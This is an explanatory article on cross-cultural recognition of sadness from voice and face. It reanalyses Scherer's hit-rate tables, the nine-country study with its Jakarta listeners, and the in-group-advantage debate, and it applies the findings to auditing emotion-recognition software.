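# Recognising sadness from voice and face across cultures, and auditing emotion-recognition AI

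## What sadness looks and sounds like, and how recognition is scored

Emotion recognition means judging a person's emotional state from outward signs, chiefly the voice and the face. Psychologists have been measuring how well people do this since at least the 1930s. For the voice, much of the evidence comes from Klaus Scherer, an emotion psychologist at the University of Geneva. He has reported in several reviews that people recognise sadness less often from a voice than from a face, and that non-Western listeners and viewers score below Western ones. Software now attempts the same task, which raises the practical question of whether it recognises sadness equally well in everyone.

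An emotion-recognition system is software that infers a person's emotion from voice, face or other bodily data. A speech system converts a recording into numbers that describe pitch, loudness and timing, or passes the nearly raw sound to a neural network. It then gives a score for each emotion on a fixed list, such as anger .10, joy .05, sadness .70 and neutral .15. A facial system locates the face in a photograph or video frames and scores it in much the same way. Some systems instead give positions on scales, usually from calm to excited and from unpleasant to pleasant. Suppose a call-centre program analyses ten seconds of a customer's voice and gives "sad" the highest score. To judge how often such a result is right, and whether it is right as often for customers from Jakarta as for those from Cologne, or for 75-year-olds as for 25-year-olds, one needs to know which signs sadness leaves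 in a voice or face and what counts as a correct answer.

### The cues

A sad voice is typically slow and rather flat, and often quiet. Scherer, Clark-Polner and Mortillaro (2011), in *In the eye of the beholder?*, tabulate how it differs from neutral speech. Sad speakers produce fewer syllables per second and articulate less precisely. Their pitch is lower on average, varies within a narrower range, and drops less at the end of a sentence. Their loudness is lower or unchanged, and less of the sound energy lies in the high frequencies, which makes the voice duller. Juslin and Laukka (2003), in *Communication of Emotions in Vocal Expression and Music Performance*, reviewed 104 studies of the voice and found that the cue patterns for each emotion generally agree with predictions Scherer made in 1986 from the bodily changes that accompany it.

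Sad speakers slow down, but this does not prove that listeners use slowness to detect sadness. Resynthesis experiments test this directly by digitally altering one property of a real utterance and asking listeners what they hear. Scherer (2003), in *Vocal communication of emotion*, reports that listeners heard both a narrow pitch range and slow speech as sad, and that pitch range affected their judgments more than any other property his group altered. The effects barely depended on the speaker or the words.

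The word "sad" covers at least two different states, though. One is quiet and resigned. The other is despair, with crying and agitation, and it sounds quite unlike the list above. Rainer Banse and Scherer had actors portray both, among 14 emotions, and then estimated how much each acoustic property contributed to listeners' ratings when the others stayed fixed. Low energy contributed most to ratings of sadness (a standardised weight of −.54, where 0 means no influence), and average pitch hardly mattered (.11). High pitch contributed most to ratings of despair (.39), while low pitch contributed strongly to ratings of boredom (−.41). A listener who takes a low voice as a sign of sadness would therefore miss despairing people and probably mistake many bored people for sad ones. Scherer suspects that similar mix-ups explain some of the contradictory findings on anger and joy, because researchers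 seldom specify which variety of an emotion their actors portrayed.

Emotions generally overlap in their cues. *Emotional expression in music*, a study of musical cues that draws on the speech literature, links low pitch to boredom, sadness and peacefulness. Listeners cope because the cues are partly redundant, so if one is missing or ambiguous, another can take its place.

The textbook sad face has the inner ends of the eyebrows raised and the corners of the lips pulled down. Researchers describe such movements with the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of the smallest visible facial movements that the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. Professional actors' portrayals matched the textbook poorly when Scherer and Heiner Ellgring coded them. Lip corners were lowered in 13% of the sad portrayals and none of the despairing ones, while brows were lowered in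 63% of the sad and 94% of the despairing portrayals. Half of the sad faces had parted lips, and 44% of the despairing faces had raised cheeks, a movement that no actor used for quiet sadness. Raters still recognised the portrayals fairly well, according to Scherer and colleagues in the 2011 review, so they evidently relied on partial patterns. The percentages come from actors in a single study and should not carry much weight.

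### From a state to a judgment

Scherer adapted the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model of perception to separate what sad people do from what others make of it. The expresser is the person whose voice or face is judged, and the perceiver is the person who judges it (Scherer's papers call them "encoder" and "decoder"). The expresser's state changes the voice and face in measurable ways, and these changes are called cues. The cues travel to the perceiver through air, a phone line or a camera, and are altered to some degree on the way. The perceiver infers a state from the cues that arrive. The model is named for the shape of its diagram, in which one state fans out into many cues that converge on one judgment, roughly as light does through a lens.

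If the judgment is wrong, the fault can lie in expression, in transmission or in inference.

Expression fails when an emotion produces no reliable outward signs. People regulate what they show, particularly when an emotion is intense, and a sad person may sound normal. Culture can also affect expression. Scherer and colleagues cite studies of tonal and non-tonal languages in which speakers from different cultures used pitch and speech rate differently to express emotion.

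Transmission fails when the channel distorts the cues. In Scherer's example, old telephone lines cut off much of the upper frequency range, so listeners heard voices as lower than they were and overestimated speakers' ages. He notes that callers often could not tell mother from daughter. Lower pitch and weaker high frequencies are also cues of sadness, so a bad line could plausibly make a neutral caller sound sadder, although Scherer reports no test of this.

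Inference fails when the perceiver receives the cues intact but applies the wrong rule to them, through inexperience or a false stereotype. Perceivers can agree with each other and still make this mistake, as Scherer found in a study of personality among German and American men in simulated jury discussions. Listeners correctly judged extroversion from the voice. They also agreed that men with warm, resonant, low-pitched voices were emotionally stable, but voice pitch in these men was unrelated to emotional stability.

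An accuracy score alone cannot separate these three kinds of failure, and most cross-cultural studies report only accuracy scores. Scherer wrote in 2003 that nobody had yet tested the complete model for emotions. Bänziger, Hosoya and Scherer (2015) did so in *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* for fear, anger, happiness and sadness, using actors' recordings from two cultures and languages. They measured the acoustic cues, asked listeners how the voices sounded, and estimated how much the cues and the listeners' impressions each contributed to the emotion the listeners inferred. Arousal, meaning how activated or calm the speaker seems, played the central part.

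Studies also differ in which part of the model they hold constant. Scherer mostly played the same recordings to different groups of listeners, so any gap between groups had to come from the listeners or from how well their habits matched the speakers'. Testing one system on many groups of users holds the perceiver constant instead, so the gaps come from differences in how people express sadness, how well the microphone or camera captures it, and how well the system's fixed rules suit each group.

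### Scoring the answers

Most of the experiments use forced choice, in which the perceiver must pick one emotion from a short list. In a typical one, *Emotion Inferences from Vocal Expression Correlate Across Languages and Cultures* (Scherer, Banse and Wallbott, 2001), four professional German actors spoke nonsense sentences made from syllables of six European languages ("Hat sundig pron you venzy"). In nine countries, 428 students labelled 30 of the recordings as neutral, angry, fearful, joyful or sad. Students who heard a blend could instead circle two labels, each of which counted as half.

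A confusion matrix lays out the results. Each column below holds the recordings of one intended emotion, and the rows show what percentage of the German listeners' answers went to each label. (Columns fall a little short of 100 because some answers were missing.)

| Answer given | Meant as neutral | Meant as anger | Meant as fear | Meant as joy | Meant as sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 88 | 9 | 2 | 34 | 14 |
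| Anger | 5 | 79 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Fear | 1 | 4 | 74 | 5 | 2 |
| Joy | 0 | 2 | 3 | 48 | 1 |
| Sadness | 4 | 4 | 15 | 7 | 80 |

The hit rate for sadness, which engineers call recall, is the share of sad recordings that listeners judged sad, here 80%. A recording counts as sad if the actor set out to express sadness, which is a debatable standard. The rest of the sadness column shows how listeners judged the other sad recordings, mostly as neutral. The sadness row shows the opposite error. These listeners judged 15% of the fearful recordings sad, along with 7% of the joyful ones and 4% each of the angry and neutral ones. The false-sadness rate, averaged over those four columns, is 7.5%.

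The Indonesian listeners had a hit rate of 58%. Their false-sadness rate, computed in the same way, was 17.5%, largely because they called a third of the fearful recordings sad. If all five categories were equally common, a German listener's "sad" answer would be correct about 73% of the time and an Indonesian listener's about 45%, a wider gap than the hit rates alone show.

In the extreme case, a perceiver who answers "sad" every time gets a perfect hit rate for sadness and knows nothing. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this. It compares the observed share of correct answers, p(o), with the share one would expect, p(e), if the perceiver gave the same mix of answers without regard to the recordings:

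kappa = (p(o) − p(e)) / (1 − p(e))

A kappa of 1 means perfect recognition, and 0 means no better than guessing. Eight of the 30 recordings were sad, so a listener who always answers "sad" is right 27% of the time. The share expected by chance is also 27%, so kappa is 0. Scherer and colleagues used kappa because listeners guess and use the labels unevenly. The Germans, with 74% correct overall, reached .67, and the Indonesians, with 52%, reached .39, which is still far better than guessing. Kappa covers the whole test, not sadness alone, and calculating it requires the full confusion matrix, which Scherer complains that many studies, including recent ones, do not print.

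The other obstacle to comparing studies is the length of the list. Someone who guesses evenly among k options is right 1/k of the time, so chance is 20% with five options and 10% with ten. Hall, Andrzejewski and colleagues (2008), in *Accuracy of judging others' traits and states*, put results from many tests on one scale with the proportion index, or pi (no relation to the circle), which Robert Rosenthal and Donald Rubin introduced in 1989. It converts a hit rate into the hit rate one would expect with only two options:

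pi = P(k − 1) / (1 + P(k − 2))

In the formula for pi, P is the hit rate as a proportion and k is the number of options. Guessing (P = 1/k) always scores .50, however many options there are. A hit rate of 70% with five options gives pi = (.70 × 4) / (1 + .70 × 3) = 2.8 / 3.1 = .90. With ten options it gives 6.3 / 6.6 = .95, and with two options it stays at .70, a much weaker performance. Equivalently, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the number of wrong options. In the study with 14 emotions, Banse and Scherer's listeners averaged 48% correct, which looks poor beside the German students' 74% with five labels, but both convert to .92.

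The index treats all the wrong options as equally likely to be chosen, which is a particular problem for sadness. A listener who can hear only whether a voice is calm or excited, given a sad recording and five labels, would have to guess between "neutral" and "sad". The resulting 50% hit rate converts to a respectable pi of .80. Scherer concedes that most of these experiments test discrimination between a few alternatives, not recognition of an emotion in its own right. The 14-emotion study addresses this problem better because it included pairs, such as sadness and despair, that differ in arousal but belong to the same family. Most of the confusions fell within families, which is not what one would expect if listeners could hear only arousal.

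Pi also doesn't adjust for how easy a test's items are. Among the multiple-choice tests of emotion that Hall and colleagues collected, those with hand-picked items averaged a pi of .85 and those with unselected items .79. Scores on two established voice tests were .89 and .68. The first uses clips chosen because people tended to get them right, while the second filters or scrambles the speech to hide the words. Scherer, Banse and Wallbott also selected their items, keeping 30 of the 88 utterances they recorded, mainly those in which a group of German students had clearly heard the intended emotion.

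## Scherer's figures for sadness in voice and face

In 2003 Scherer printed a table of how often people in different countries recognise each of several emotions, with separate rows for faces and voices and for Western and non-Western perceivers. These are its hit rates for sadness, in per cent:

| Perceivers | Face | Voice | Face minus voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 79 (20 countries) | 71 (11 countries) | 8 |
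| Non-Western | 74 (11 countries) | 58 (1 country) | 16 |

Scherer took the face figures from Paul Ekman's 1994 review and the voice figures from his own group's work. Both Western and non-Western perceivers do worse with voices than with faces, and the gap is twice as wide for non-Western perceivers. They score 5 points below Western perceivers for faces and 13 points below for voices. In their 2011 review, Scherer and colleagues count Europe, North and South America and Australia as Western. They call this division unsatisfactory because it has no clear criteria and some participants in big non-Western cities may be fairly Westernised.

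The face rows of the printed table have no entry for neutral expressions. Text copied from the PDF drops this empty cell and moves every number one column to the left, so sadness wrongly appears as 80 for Western viewers and 67 for non-Western ones. Scherer writes that people recognise joy almost perfectly in the face, and the highest numbers in the two rows, 95 and 88, fall under joy only if the neutral cell stays empty.

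The means at the end of the face rows are also puzzling. They are 78 and 65, but the numbers beside them average 83 and 71. The voice means do match their rows. My best guess is that the face means include contempt, which has no column. A seventh emotion with hit rates of about 49% and 28% would produce both printed means, and in two photograph studies that Scherer and colleagues summarised in 2011, viewers recognised contempt 39% and 30% of the time. The discrepancy doesn't affect the sadness figures, but the overall gap between face and voice for Western perceivers is 16 points with the printed mean and 21 with the recalculated one.

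Sadness contributes little to the overall gap between face and voice. Western perceivers recognised joy in 95% of faces and 57% of voices, and disgust in 80% and 31%. They recognised anger about equally well in both (78% and 77%), and sadness had the next smallest difference. Scherer suggests that evolution favoured the voice for emotions worth signalling over a distance, such as fear and anger, and the face for disgust, which mainly matters to someone eating nearby. He does not extend the argument to sadness. The short answer lists probably also make sadness easier to identify, since "neutral" is the only other quiet option.

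### Thirty-eight students in Jakarta

The non-Western voice row covers one country, and its entries (neutral 70, anger 64, fear 38, joy 28, sadness 58) are identical to the Indonesian scores in the nine-country study by Scherer and colleagues, which used nonsense sentences. So the 58% for sadness comes from 38 students in Jakarta who listened to four German radio actors. Each student judged the eight sad clips, for a total of 304 judgments.

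The actors recorded the clips in a Cologne broadcasting studio, working from short scenarios such as the death of a loved one for sadness. The researchers had picked these scenarios from an earlier survey because many people in every country surveyed had described similar events. In each country, an English voice announced the clip's number, the clip played twice, and the students had six seconds to mark an answer on a sheet in their own language. Collaborators translated the labels and instructions, then had them translated back into English as a check.

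Most of the equipment, including the headphones, was the same everywhere, and so was the volume, except in Germany. Scherer left his German university before data collection was complete, when only 14 students had been tested there, so his colleague Harald Wallbott played the tape over loudspeakers to 70 students in a lecture hall. The results of the two German groups correlated at .89, so the change probably made little difference. The study had no outside funding and was run wherever a colleague was willing to do it, which is why it covers eight Western countries and one other.

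| Country | Listeners | Sadness (%) | All five categories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 70 | 80 | 74 |
| Switzerland (French-speaking) | 45 | 71 | 69 |
| Great Britain | 40 | 82 | 68 |
| Netherlands | 60 | 69 | 68 |
| United States | 32 | 73 | 68 |
| Italy | 43 | 68 | 67 |
| France | 51 | 67 | 66 |
| Spain | 49 | 71 | 62 |
| Indonesia | 38 | 58 | 52 |

Scherer and colleagues point out that overall accuracy falls as the listeners' language becomes less like German, from Germanic languages to Romance languages to Indonesian. They explain the high Swiss score by the German lessons that Swiss pupils must take. The scores for sadness mostly do not follow this order. The British did slightly better than the Germans, and the Spanish did better than the Dutch. Only Indonesia's last place fits, 9 points below France and 14 below the average of the seven Western countries other than Germany.

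Scherer and colleagues compared the countries in pairs with t tests, and only Germany and Indonesia differed significantly (p = .03). Comparing Indonesia with the average of the other Western countries gave p = .08. Both tests were one-tailed, so they could detect a difference only in the expected direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double the p values and leave both above the usual threshold of .05. Both tests also compared accuracy across all five categories, not accuracy for sadness alone.

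However, these results are weak because of what the tests used as data. An ordinary two-sample t test on the five hit rates in each country's row reproduces both p values, so each country supplied five data points, however many students had listened. When Scherer and colleagues instead analysed the scores of the 428 individual listeners, country had a clear effect (p < .001) and accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation, although this analysis covers all nine countries and all five categories together. For sadness in Jakarta, where 38 students judged eight clips each, a rough calculation gives a standard error of about 3 points for the average, so luck in the choice of students is unlikely to explain the 14-point shortfall.

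I would worry more about the clips. Averaged over all nine countries, listeners recognised five of the eight sad clips between 81% and 89% of the time, and the other three 55%, 51% and 37% of the time. Most listeners (60%) heard the last of these as neutral. Without the three hard clips, the average would rise from 72% to 86%, a change as large as the gap between Jakarta and the Western countries. Another set of eight similar clips could easily move the average by 7 points either way. This matters less for comparing countries, since they all heard the same clips, than for comparing the voice with the face. Those two figures come from entirely different material, and they differ by only 8 points in the Western countries.

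The answers also depended on the individual speaker. One actress recorded a neutral, an angry, a fearful and a joyful clip that each drew between 27% and 31% "sad" answers, perhaps because her voice simply sounds sad to most people. Recognition of the different emotions also depended heavily on whether a man or a woman was speaking, and this effect was larger than that of country (.37 against .26 on the same scale of explained variation). Scherer and colleagues declined to interpret it because they had only two men and two women. That seems right, but the same reservation applies to any conclusion about sad voices in general.

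Here is how the students in Jakarta answered, laid out like the earlier German table, with the German figures in brackets.

| Answer given | Meant as neutral | Meant as anger | Meant as fear | Meant as joy | Meant as sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70 (88) | 13 (9) | 7 (2) | 29 (34) | 20 (14) |
| Anger | 13 (5) | 64 (79) | 1 (3) | 13 (6) | 1 (1) |
| Fear | 3 (1) | 7 (4) | 38 (74) | 11 (5) | 15 (2) |
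| Joy | 4 (0) | 9 (2) | 21 (3) | 28 (48) | 5 (1) |
| Sadness | 11 (4) | 7 (4) | 33 (15) | 19 (7) | 58 (80) |

The Jakarta students judged the fearful clips sad nearly as often as fearful (33% and 38%). They also took 15% of the sad clips for fearful ones, a mistake the Germans almost never made, and heard sadness in 19% of the joyful clips, against 7% for the Germans. Reluctance to answer "sad" cannot explain their lower hit rate, because they gave that answer more often than the Germans did (the bottom row adds up to 128 against 110, out of 500). They were worse at telling sad clips from the rest. Somebody who hears only how excited a voice is would be unlikely to make these mistakes, because fear and joy usually sound excited and sadness doesn't.

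Scherer and colleagues emphasise the similarities between countries. The patterns of errors correlate at .85 on average across pairs of countries, and at .75 even between Indonesia and Germany. They take this as evidence that people everywhere use similar rules to infer emotion from a voice. They offer several explanations for the lower Indonesian accuracy. Traces of European intonation and rhythm may have survived in the nonsense speech, the students may have had less practice with this sort of test, the translated instructions may have differed in nuance, or the two cultures may express emotions differently. The study cannot be used to distinguish among these explanations, since all the speakers were German. Testing whether listeners do better with speakers from their own culture (an in-group advantage) requires speakers as well as listeners from several cultures.

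### The 2011 update

Eight years after the first table, Scherer and colleagues reviewed the literature again and sorted the studies by the cultures of both the expressers and the perceivers. The hit rates for sadness are below.

| Expressers | Material | Western perceivers (%) | Non-Western perceivers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | Photographs | 73.6 | 68.0 |
| Western | Video without sound | 58.5 | no data |
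| Western | Voice | 69.3 | 60.3 |
| Non-Western | Photographs | 57.9 | 52.7 |
| Non-Western | Video without sound | 68.0 | no data |
| Non-Western | Voice | 79.3 | no data |

The rows for photographs and voices of Western expressers best match the 2003 table, and the gaps between photograph and voice scores have roughly halved. Western perceivers now score 4 points lower for sadness from the voice than from photographs, and non-Western perceivers score 8 points lower. Non-Western listeners recognised sadness best from the voice, followed by anger at 50.3%, with joy last at 24.0%.

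The 60.3 is the average of only three samples: the Indonesian 58, a Japanese 70 and a Taiwanese 53. The Japanese and Taiwanese figures come from a 1983 experiment by van Bezooijen, Otto and Heenan, who had Dutch adults speak standard sentences in various emotions and played the recordings to groups of about 40 young adults in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan.

The average of 60.3 leaves out a fourth sample listed in the review's appendix. In that sample, from a 2001 study by Graham and colleagues, Japanese listeners recognised sadness in American speakers only 36% of the time. Including them would lower the average to 54.3. The Western average of 69.3, which covers 24 samples, does include the American and Spanish listeners from the same study, who scored 39% and 46%. The table puts Western listeners 9 points ahead, but the gap is 11 points if the whole study is left out and 15 if all of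 it is included.

It is more informative to compare each non-Western sample with the listeners from the speakers' country who heard the same recordings. The proportion index, pi, is in brackets.

| Speakers | Non-Western listeners | Their hit rate (pi) | Home listeners' hit rate (pi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Indonesian | 58% (.85) | 80% (.94) |
| Dutch | Taiwanese | 53% (.91) | 73% (.96) |
| Dutch | Japanese | 70% (.95) | 73% (.96) |
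| American | Japanese | 36% (.80) | 39% (.79) |

The Japanese listeners scored within 3 points of the home listeners in both studies, and adjusting for the number of options removes the difference. The Indonesian and Taiwanese listeners scored at least 20 points below the home listeners. An average "non-Western" score describes neither pattern, and four samples are far too few to say which is more typical. The recordings made a bigger difference than the listeners, with hit rates among the home listeners alone ranging from 39% to 80%.

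The figure for photographs, 68.0, is based on more samples (26), but they are a mixed collection. The hit rates run from 29%, for Gabonese viewers of Canadian faces, to 100%, for Malaysian viewers of American ones. The Gabonese had ten options, while some of the New Guinean samples had two. On the proportion index, 29% with ten options (.79) is slightly better than 77% with two (.77), the result for one of those New Guinean samples. Some viewers also seem to appear twice. Two Japanese rows have identical figures for five of six emotions, as do two rows from New Guinea, probably because successive publications reported the same viewers.

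One can also roughly compare face and voice within a country. In a 1987 study led by Ekman, viewers in Sumatra, Indonesia, recognised sadness in photographs of Americans 91% of the time, and German viewers did so 83% of the time. In the nine-country study, Indonesians recognised sadness in the voice 58% of the time and Germans 80%. The Indonesian gap of 33 points is double the one in the 2003 table. The two studies tested different people on different material more than a decade apart, and the Germans had the advantage of hearing German speakers, so I wouldn't rely on the exact size of the gap. But it suggests that the students in Jakarta had trouble with these voices in particular, rather than with sadness or the labels for it.

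### Photographs, video and voice

Most of the photographs in these studies show carefully posed faces, which Scherer and colleagues compare to emoticons. When studies use video instead, the face's advantage over the voice disappears or reverses. In the 2011 table, Western perceivers recognised sadness in 58.5% of the silent videos and 69.3% of the voice recordings.

The reversal is largely an artefact of one 1978 study, which supplied three of the eight samples behind the 58.5% average. In that study, American, British and Mexican raters watched schizophrenic and healthy American women and chose among three emotions. They identified sadness correctly 44%, 42% and 35% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. The other five samples average 69.4%, level with the figure for the voice.

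Even this comparison mixes different people and materials. A few research groups have tested sadness in face and voice within one project, usually by presenting the picture and sound from a film of an actor separately. Their results are in the appendix to the 2011 review.

| Expressers | Options | Video (%) | Speech (%) | Video with sound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six German actors, 1986 | 4 | 63 | 57 | 66 |
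| Actors in a Geneva recognition test, 2009 | 10 | 72 | 72 | 80 |
| Dutch expressers, 2009 | 10 | 86 | 82 | not tested |
| French-speaking actors, 2010, first set | 15 | 58 | 50 | 67 |
| French-speaking actors, 2010, second set | 15 | 68 | 40 | 56 |

The face is ahead in four of the five rows and level in the other, with differences of 6, 0, 4, 8 and 28 points. The face therefore seems to have a moderate advantage, at least when Westerners judge Western expressers, but it is smaller than the overall difference between face and voice would suggest and varies a lot with the material. All but the Dutch row come from Scherer's laboratory or his close collaborators. "The voice" in Scherer's tables nearly always means speech, but the Dutch researchers also recorded wordless emotional sounds. Listeners recognised sadness in 97% of those, better than in the faces or the speech.

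The second row comes from *Emotion recognition from expressions in face, voice, and body* (Bänziger, Grandjean and Scherer, 2009), which presents a test of how well individuals recognise emotions. The test reuses recordings from the 14-emotion study described earlier. According to the University of Geneva's *Multimodal Emotion Recognition Test (MERT) User Manual*, it has 30 portrayals, three for each of ten emotions, with sadness and despair as separate answers. Each portrayal appears four times, as a still picture, a silent video, a sound recording and a video with sound.

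The equal scores of 72% for voice and video rest on a handful of portrayals that the participants met repeatedly, though they are probably the best-known counterexample to the idea that sadness is easier to see than to hear. In the order printed in the manual, the fifth item is a silent video of a sad actor and the sixth is the soundtrack of the same portrayal. Anyone who recognised sadness in the fifth could easily give the same answer for the sixth, which would pull the scores for face and voice together. The 80% for video with sound is also generous, because Scherer and colleagues counted confusions between sadness and despair as correct when they compiled it.

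The still pictures did worst, at 57%. The researchers cut them from the videos instead of having the actors pose for a photographer, and Scherer and colleagues think this is why they scored so much lower than the usual photograph collections. So the 73.6 for photographs in the 2011 table measures how well people recognise a sad face posed to be recognised. A frame from an ordinary camera is more like the stills. Bänziger and colleagues also found that recognising emotions by eye and by ear seem to be separate abilities.

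### When software is the perceiver

The 58% for Jakarta measures how well Indonesian listeners recognised sadness in German speakers' voices. It does not measure how well anyone recognises sadness in an Indonesian voice. That matters more to an Indonesian customer whose call goes through emotion-recognition software, because the software is listening and the customer is speaking.

In an older study, Rainer Banse and Scherer applied two statistical classification methods to the acoustic measurements of their 14-emotion recordings. Scherer reports that the methods confused the emotions in much the same way as human listeners did. The recordings all came from one set of actors, so the comparison can't show whether this holds for speakers from elsewhere.

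If a company trains its system on Western recordings labelled by Western annotators (people paid to say which emotion a recording shows), the closest human equivalent is a Western perceiver. Western perceivers' hit rate for sadness in photographs is 73.6% for Western expressers and 57.9% for non-Western ones. For voices, it is 69.3% for Western expressers and 79.3% for non-Western ones. These figures are weak evidence that such a system would miss sadness more often in non-Western faces and less often in non-Western voices.

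Non-Western viewers did worse with non-Western faces as well, and by the same amount: their hit rate falls from 68.0% to 52.7%. If Western viewers were misreading unfamiliar expressions, one would expect non-Western viewers to lose less. Scherer and colleagues suspect the photographs, because Western researchers have spent decades building and testing collections of Western faces. The 57.9 also averages only eight samples, which range from 38% to 76%. Two of them used spontaneous expressions, one of New Guineans and one of Chinese babies. For the other six, the same studies tested Western viewers on Western faces too:

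| Viewers | Non-Western faces | Hit rate (%) | Western faces, same study | Hit rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | Malaysian | 67 | American | 79 |
| American | Chinese | 71 | American | 80 |
| Canadian | Chinese | 65 | Canadian | 52 |
| Canadian | African | 52 | Canadian | 52 |
| Canadian | Gabonese | 38 | Canadian | 39 |
| Canadian | African | 76 | Canadian | 66 |

The two columns average 61.5% and 61.3%, so the 16-point disadvantage of non-Western faces disappears on average within studies, though not in every one. The American viewers were 12 points worse with Malaysian faces and 9 points worse with Chinese faces, while the Canadians were 13 points better with Chinese faces. A company could find either result, depending on which faces it tested. Posed faces are also a limited guide to the expressions a system has to classify in use. In the two samples with spontaneous expressions,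 Western viewers recognised sadness 46% and 48% of the time.

The 79.3 for non-Western voices comes from a single experiment by Thompson and Balkwill (2006), in *Decoding speech prosody in five languages*. They played emotionally neutral sentences, spoken with joy, anger, sadness or fear, to 20 English-speaking listeners in Canada. The 2011 appendix gives these hit rates for sadness:

| Language of the speakers | Sadness recognised (%) |
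|---|---|
| Tagalog (Philippines) | 98 |
| English (Canada) | 90 |
| German | 84 |
| Japanese | 79 |
| Chinese | 61 |

The Tagalog, Japanese and Chinese scores average 79.3%, about 11 points below the 90% that the same listeners scored in English. English is the right comparison because the 69.3% figure, which the three languages beat by 10 points, includes much harder tests, many with ten or more options where these listeners had four. Scores also varied widely among the three languages. The listeners missed 39% of the sad Chinese utterances but almost none of the Tagalog ones. They missed 10% of the English ones, and the gap between Chinese and English would be a serious disparity in a deployed system.

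Filipino speakers may express sadness especially clearly, or these particular speakers may have sounded sad to Canadian listeners whatever they were expressing, like the German actress in the nine-country study. A hit rate can't distinguish the two, and the review reports no false-sadness rates for this experiment. Across all four emotions, Thompson and Balkwill found that the listeners did best with English and worst with Japanese and Chinese.

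A system built in Jakarta from Indonesian recordings, for Indonesian callers, would fall in the remaining voice cell, non-Western listeners judging non-Western speakers. Scherer and colleagues had no data for that cell in 2011.

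## Experiments that vary the culture of both expresser and perceiver

The cell that Scherer and colleagues left empty in 2011 also bears on the Jakarta result, which used only German speakers. Suppose someone had also recorded Indonesian actors and played those clips to the German and Indonesian students. Each row below shows the hit rates for sadness that one possible cause would produce on its own. Only the 80 and the 58 come from Scherer's data, and the other numbers are invented for illustration.

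| Cause | German speakers, German listeners | German speakers, Indonesian listeners | Indonesian speakers, German listeners | Indonesian speakers, Indonesian listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesians perceive sadness less well | 80 | 58 | 80 | 58 |
| Speakers and listeners do not match | 80 | 58 | 58 | 80 |
| Indonesians express sadness less clearly | 80 | 80 | 58 | 58 |

Scherer's experiment included no Indonesian speakers, so it could not show whether Indonesians express emotion unclearly. It also could not distinguish poor perception by Indonesian listeners from a mismatch between how the speakers' and listeners' cultures express emotion. Thompson and Balkwill played speech in five languages, but only to Canadian listeners. The Canadians had trouble recognising sadness in Chinese speech, and without Chinese listeners the experiment could not show whether the speakers were unclear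 or the two cultures express sadness differently.

A balanced design fills all four cells. Call them W, X, Y and Z, in the order of the columns. Three averages then separate the causes:

perceiver effect = (W + Y)/2 − (X + Z)/2

expresser effect = (W + X)/2 − (Y + Z)/2

match effect = (W + Z)/2 − (X + Y)/2

Each row of the invented table has one effect of 22 points and two of zero, but real data mix all three. The match effect is the size of the in-group advantage. Some researchers apply a stricter test, mutual in-group advantage, which requires each group to recognise its own expressions better than the other group does. Data with a positive match effect can fail this test if one group is better at the whole task.

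An audit of one speech system on two groups of callers covers only two combinations of expresser and perceiver, like Thompson and Balkwill's experiment. It can show that the system misses sadness more often in one group. Finding out whether that group's cues are fainter or just unfamiliar to the system would require a second system trained on that group's speech.

### The pooled evidence and dialect theory

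Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady pooled 97 studies in *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (2002). People recognised emotions from other cultures at above-chance rates, but did better, by an average of 9.3 percentage points, when they shared a nation, ethnic group or region with the expresser. This advantage was smaller between groups with more contact, measured by whether they lived in the same nation, how far apart they were and how much they telephoned each other. It was largest for fear and disgust and smallest for happiness and anger, with sadness in between. Recognition across cultures was also less accurate from tone of voice than from other channels, in line with Scherer's tables.

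Laukka and Elfenbein (2021), in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression*, did the same for the voice alone. The 37 studies covered expressers from 26 cultural groups and perceivers from 44, and included wordless sounds as well as speech. They again found recognition above chance and an in-group advantage. They measured the distance between cultures with Hofstede's dimensions, which score countries on traits such as individualism. Accuracy was lower and the in-group advantage larger when the cultures were further apart.

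Elfenbein and Ambady explain such results with their dialect theory of emotion. People everywhere express emotions in broadly the same way, but each group adds its own variations, much as regions do to a common language. People therefore recognise emotions fairly well in members of other groups, and better in members of their own. In terms of the lens model, culture slightly changes both which cues expressers produce and how perceivers weigh them, and the cues and weights match best when expresser and perceiver belong to the same group.

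The theory predicts differences in acoustics as well as accuracy, and Petri Laukka, Elfenbein and colleagues tested this in 2016. They recorded 100 professional actors from the United States, Australia, India, Kenya and Singapore, all speaking English, and had listeners from the same five nations judge the recordings. Using a single language removed one obvious reason for an in-group advantage. The actors used mostly the same cues for each emotion, with small but systematic national differences. As the theory predicts, listeners' use of the cues matched the speakers' more closely when both came from the same nation. The size of the in-group advantage varied between emotions.

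### Matsumoto's objection

David Matsumoto, a psychologist at San Francisco State University, disputed this interpretation in *Methodological Requirements to Test a Possible In-Group Advantage in Judging Emotions* (2002). He argued that only balanced designs can reveal an in-group advantage, and just 21 of the 97 studies used such a design. He also argued that the expressions must be physically equivalent across cultures, with the same facial muscles contracted equally strongly, because otherwise differences between the expressions could be mistaken for differences in judgment. Finally, he said that a review must take account of how clear the expressions are. He suspected that an in-group advantage might appear only at moderate clarity, since everyone recognises very clear expressions and nobody recognises very unclear ones.

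He then re-analysed the balanced studies. The average advantage fell from 9.3 points to 3.0, which he considered negligible. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 9 points, so the data were compatible with either no advantage or one nearly as large as the original estimate.

A second set of 14 balanced studies reported effects as correlations. Their average was .24, practically the same as the .25 for all the studies, and fell to .09 only after Matsumoto left out the two largest results. Dropping the largest results always lowers an average, so leaving them out needs an independent reason. Matsumoto's doubt that the expressions in those studies were equivalent is a partial one. In one of them, a 1976 Canadian experiment by Albas and colleagues, the speakers had chosen their own words. In all, Matsumoto set aside six studies with strong effects, five of which used voices. He accepted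 that an in-group advantage, if one exists, may be in the voice.

Elfenbein and Ambady replied that Matsumoto's re-analysis contained an error and that correcting it restored their result. They also rejected his demand for identical expressions. If groups differ slightly in how they express emotions, an experimenter who selects expressions until they are identical removes the difference the experiment is meant to test. Matsumoto conceded in a footnote that this was possible, but he wanted evidence that people in different cultures express spontaneous emotions differently.

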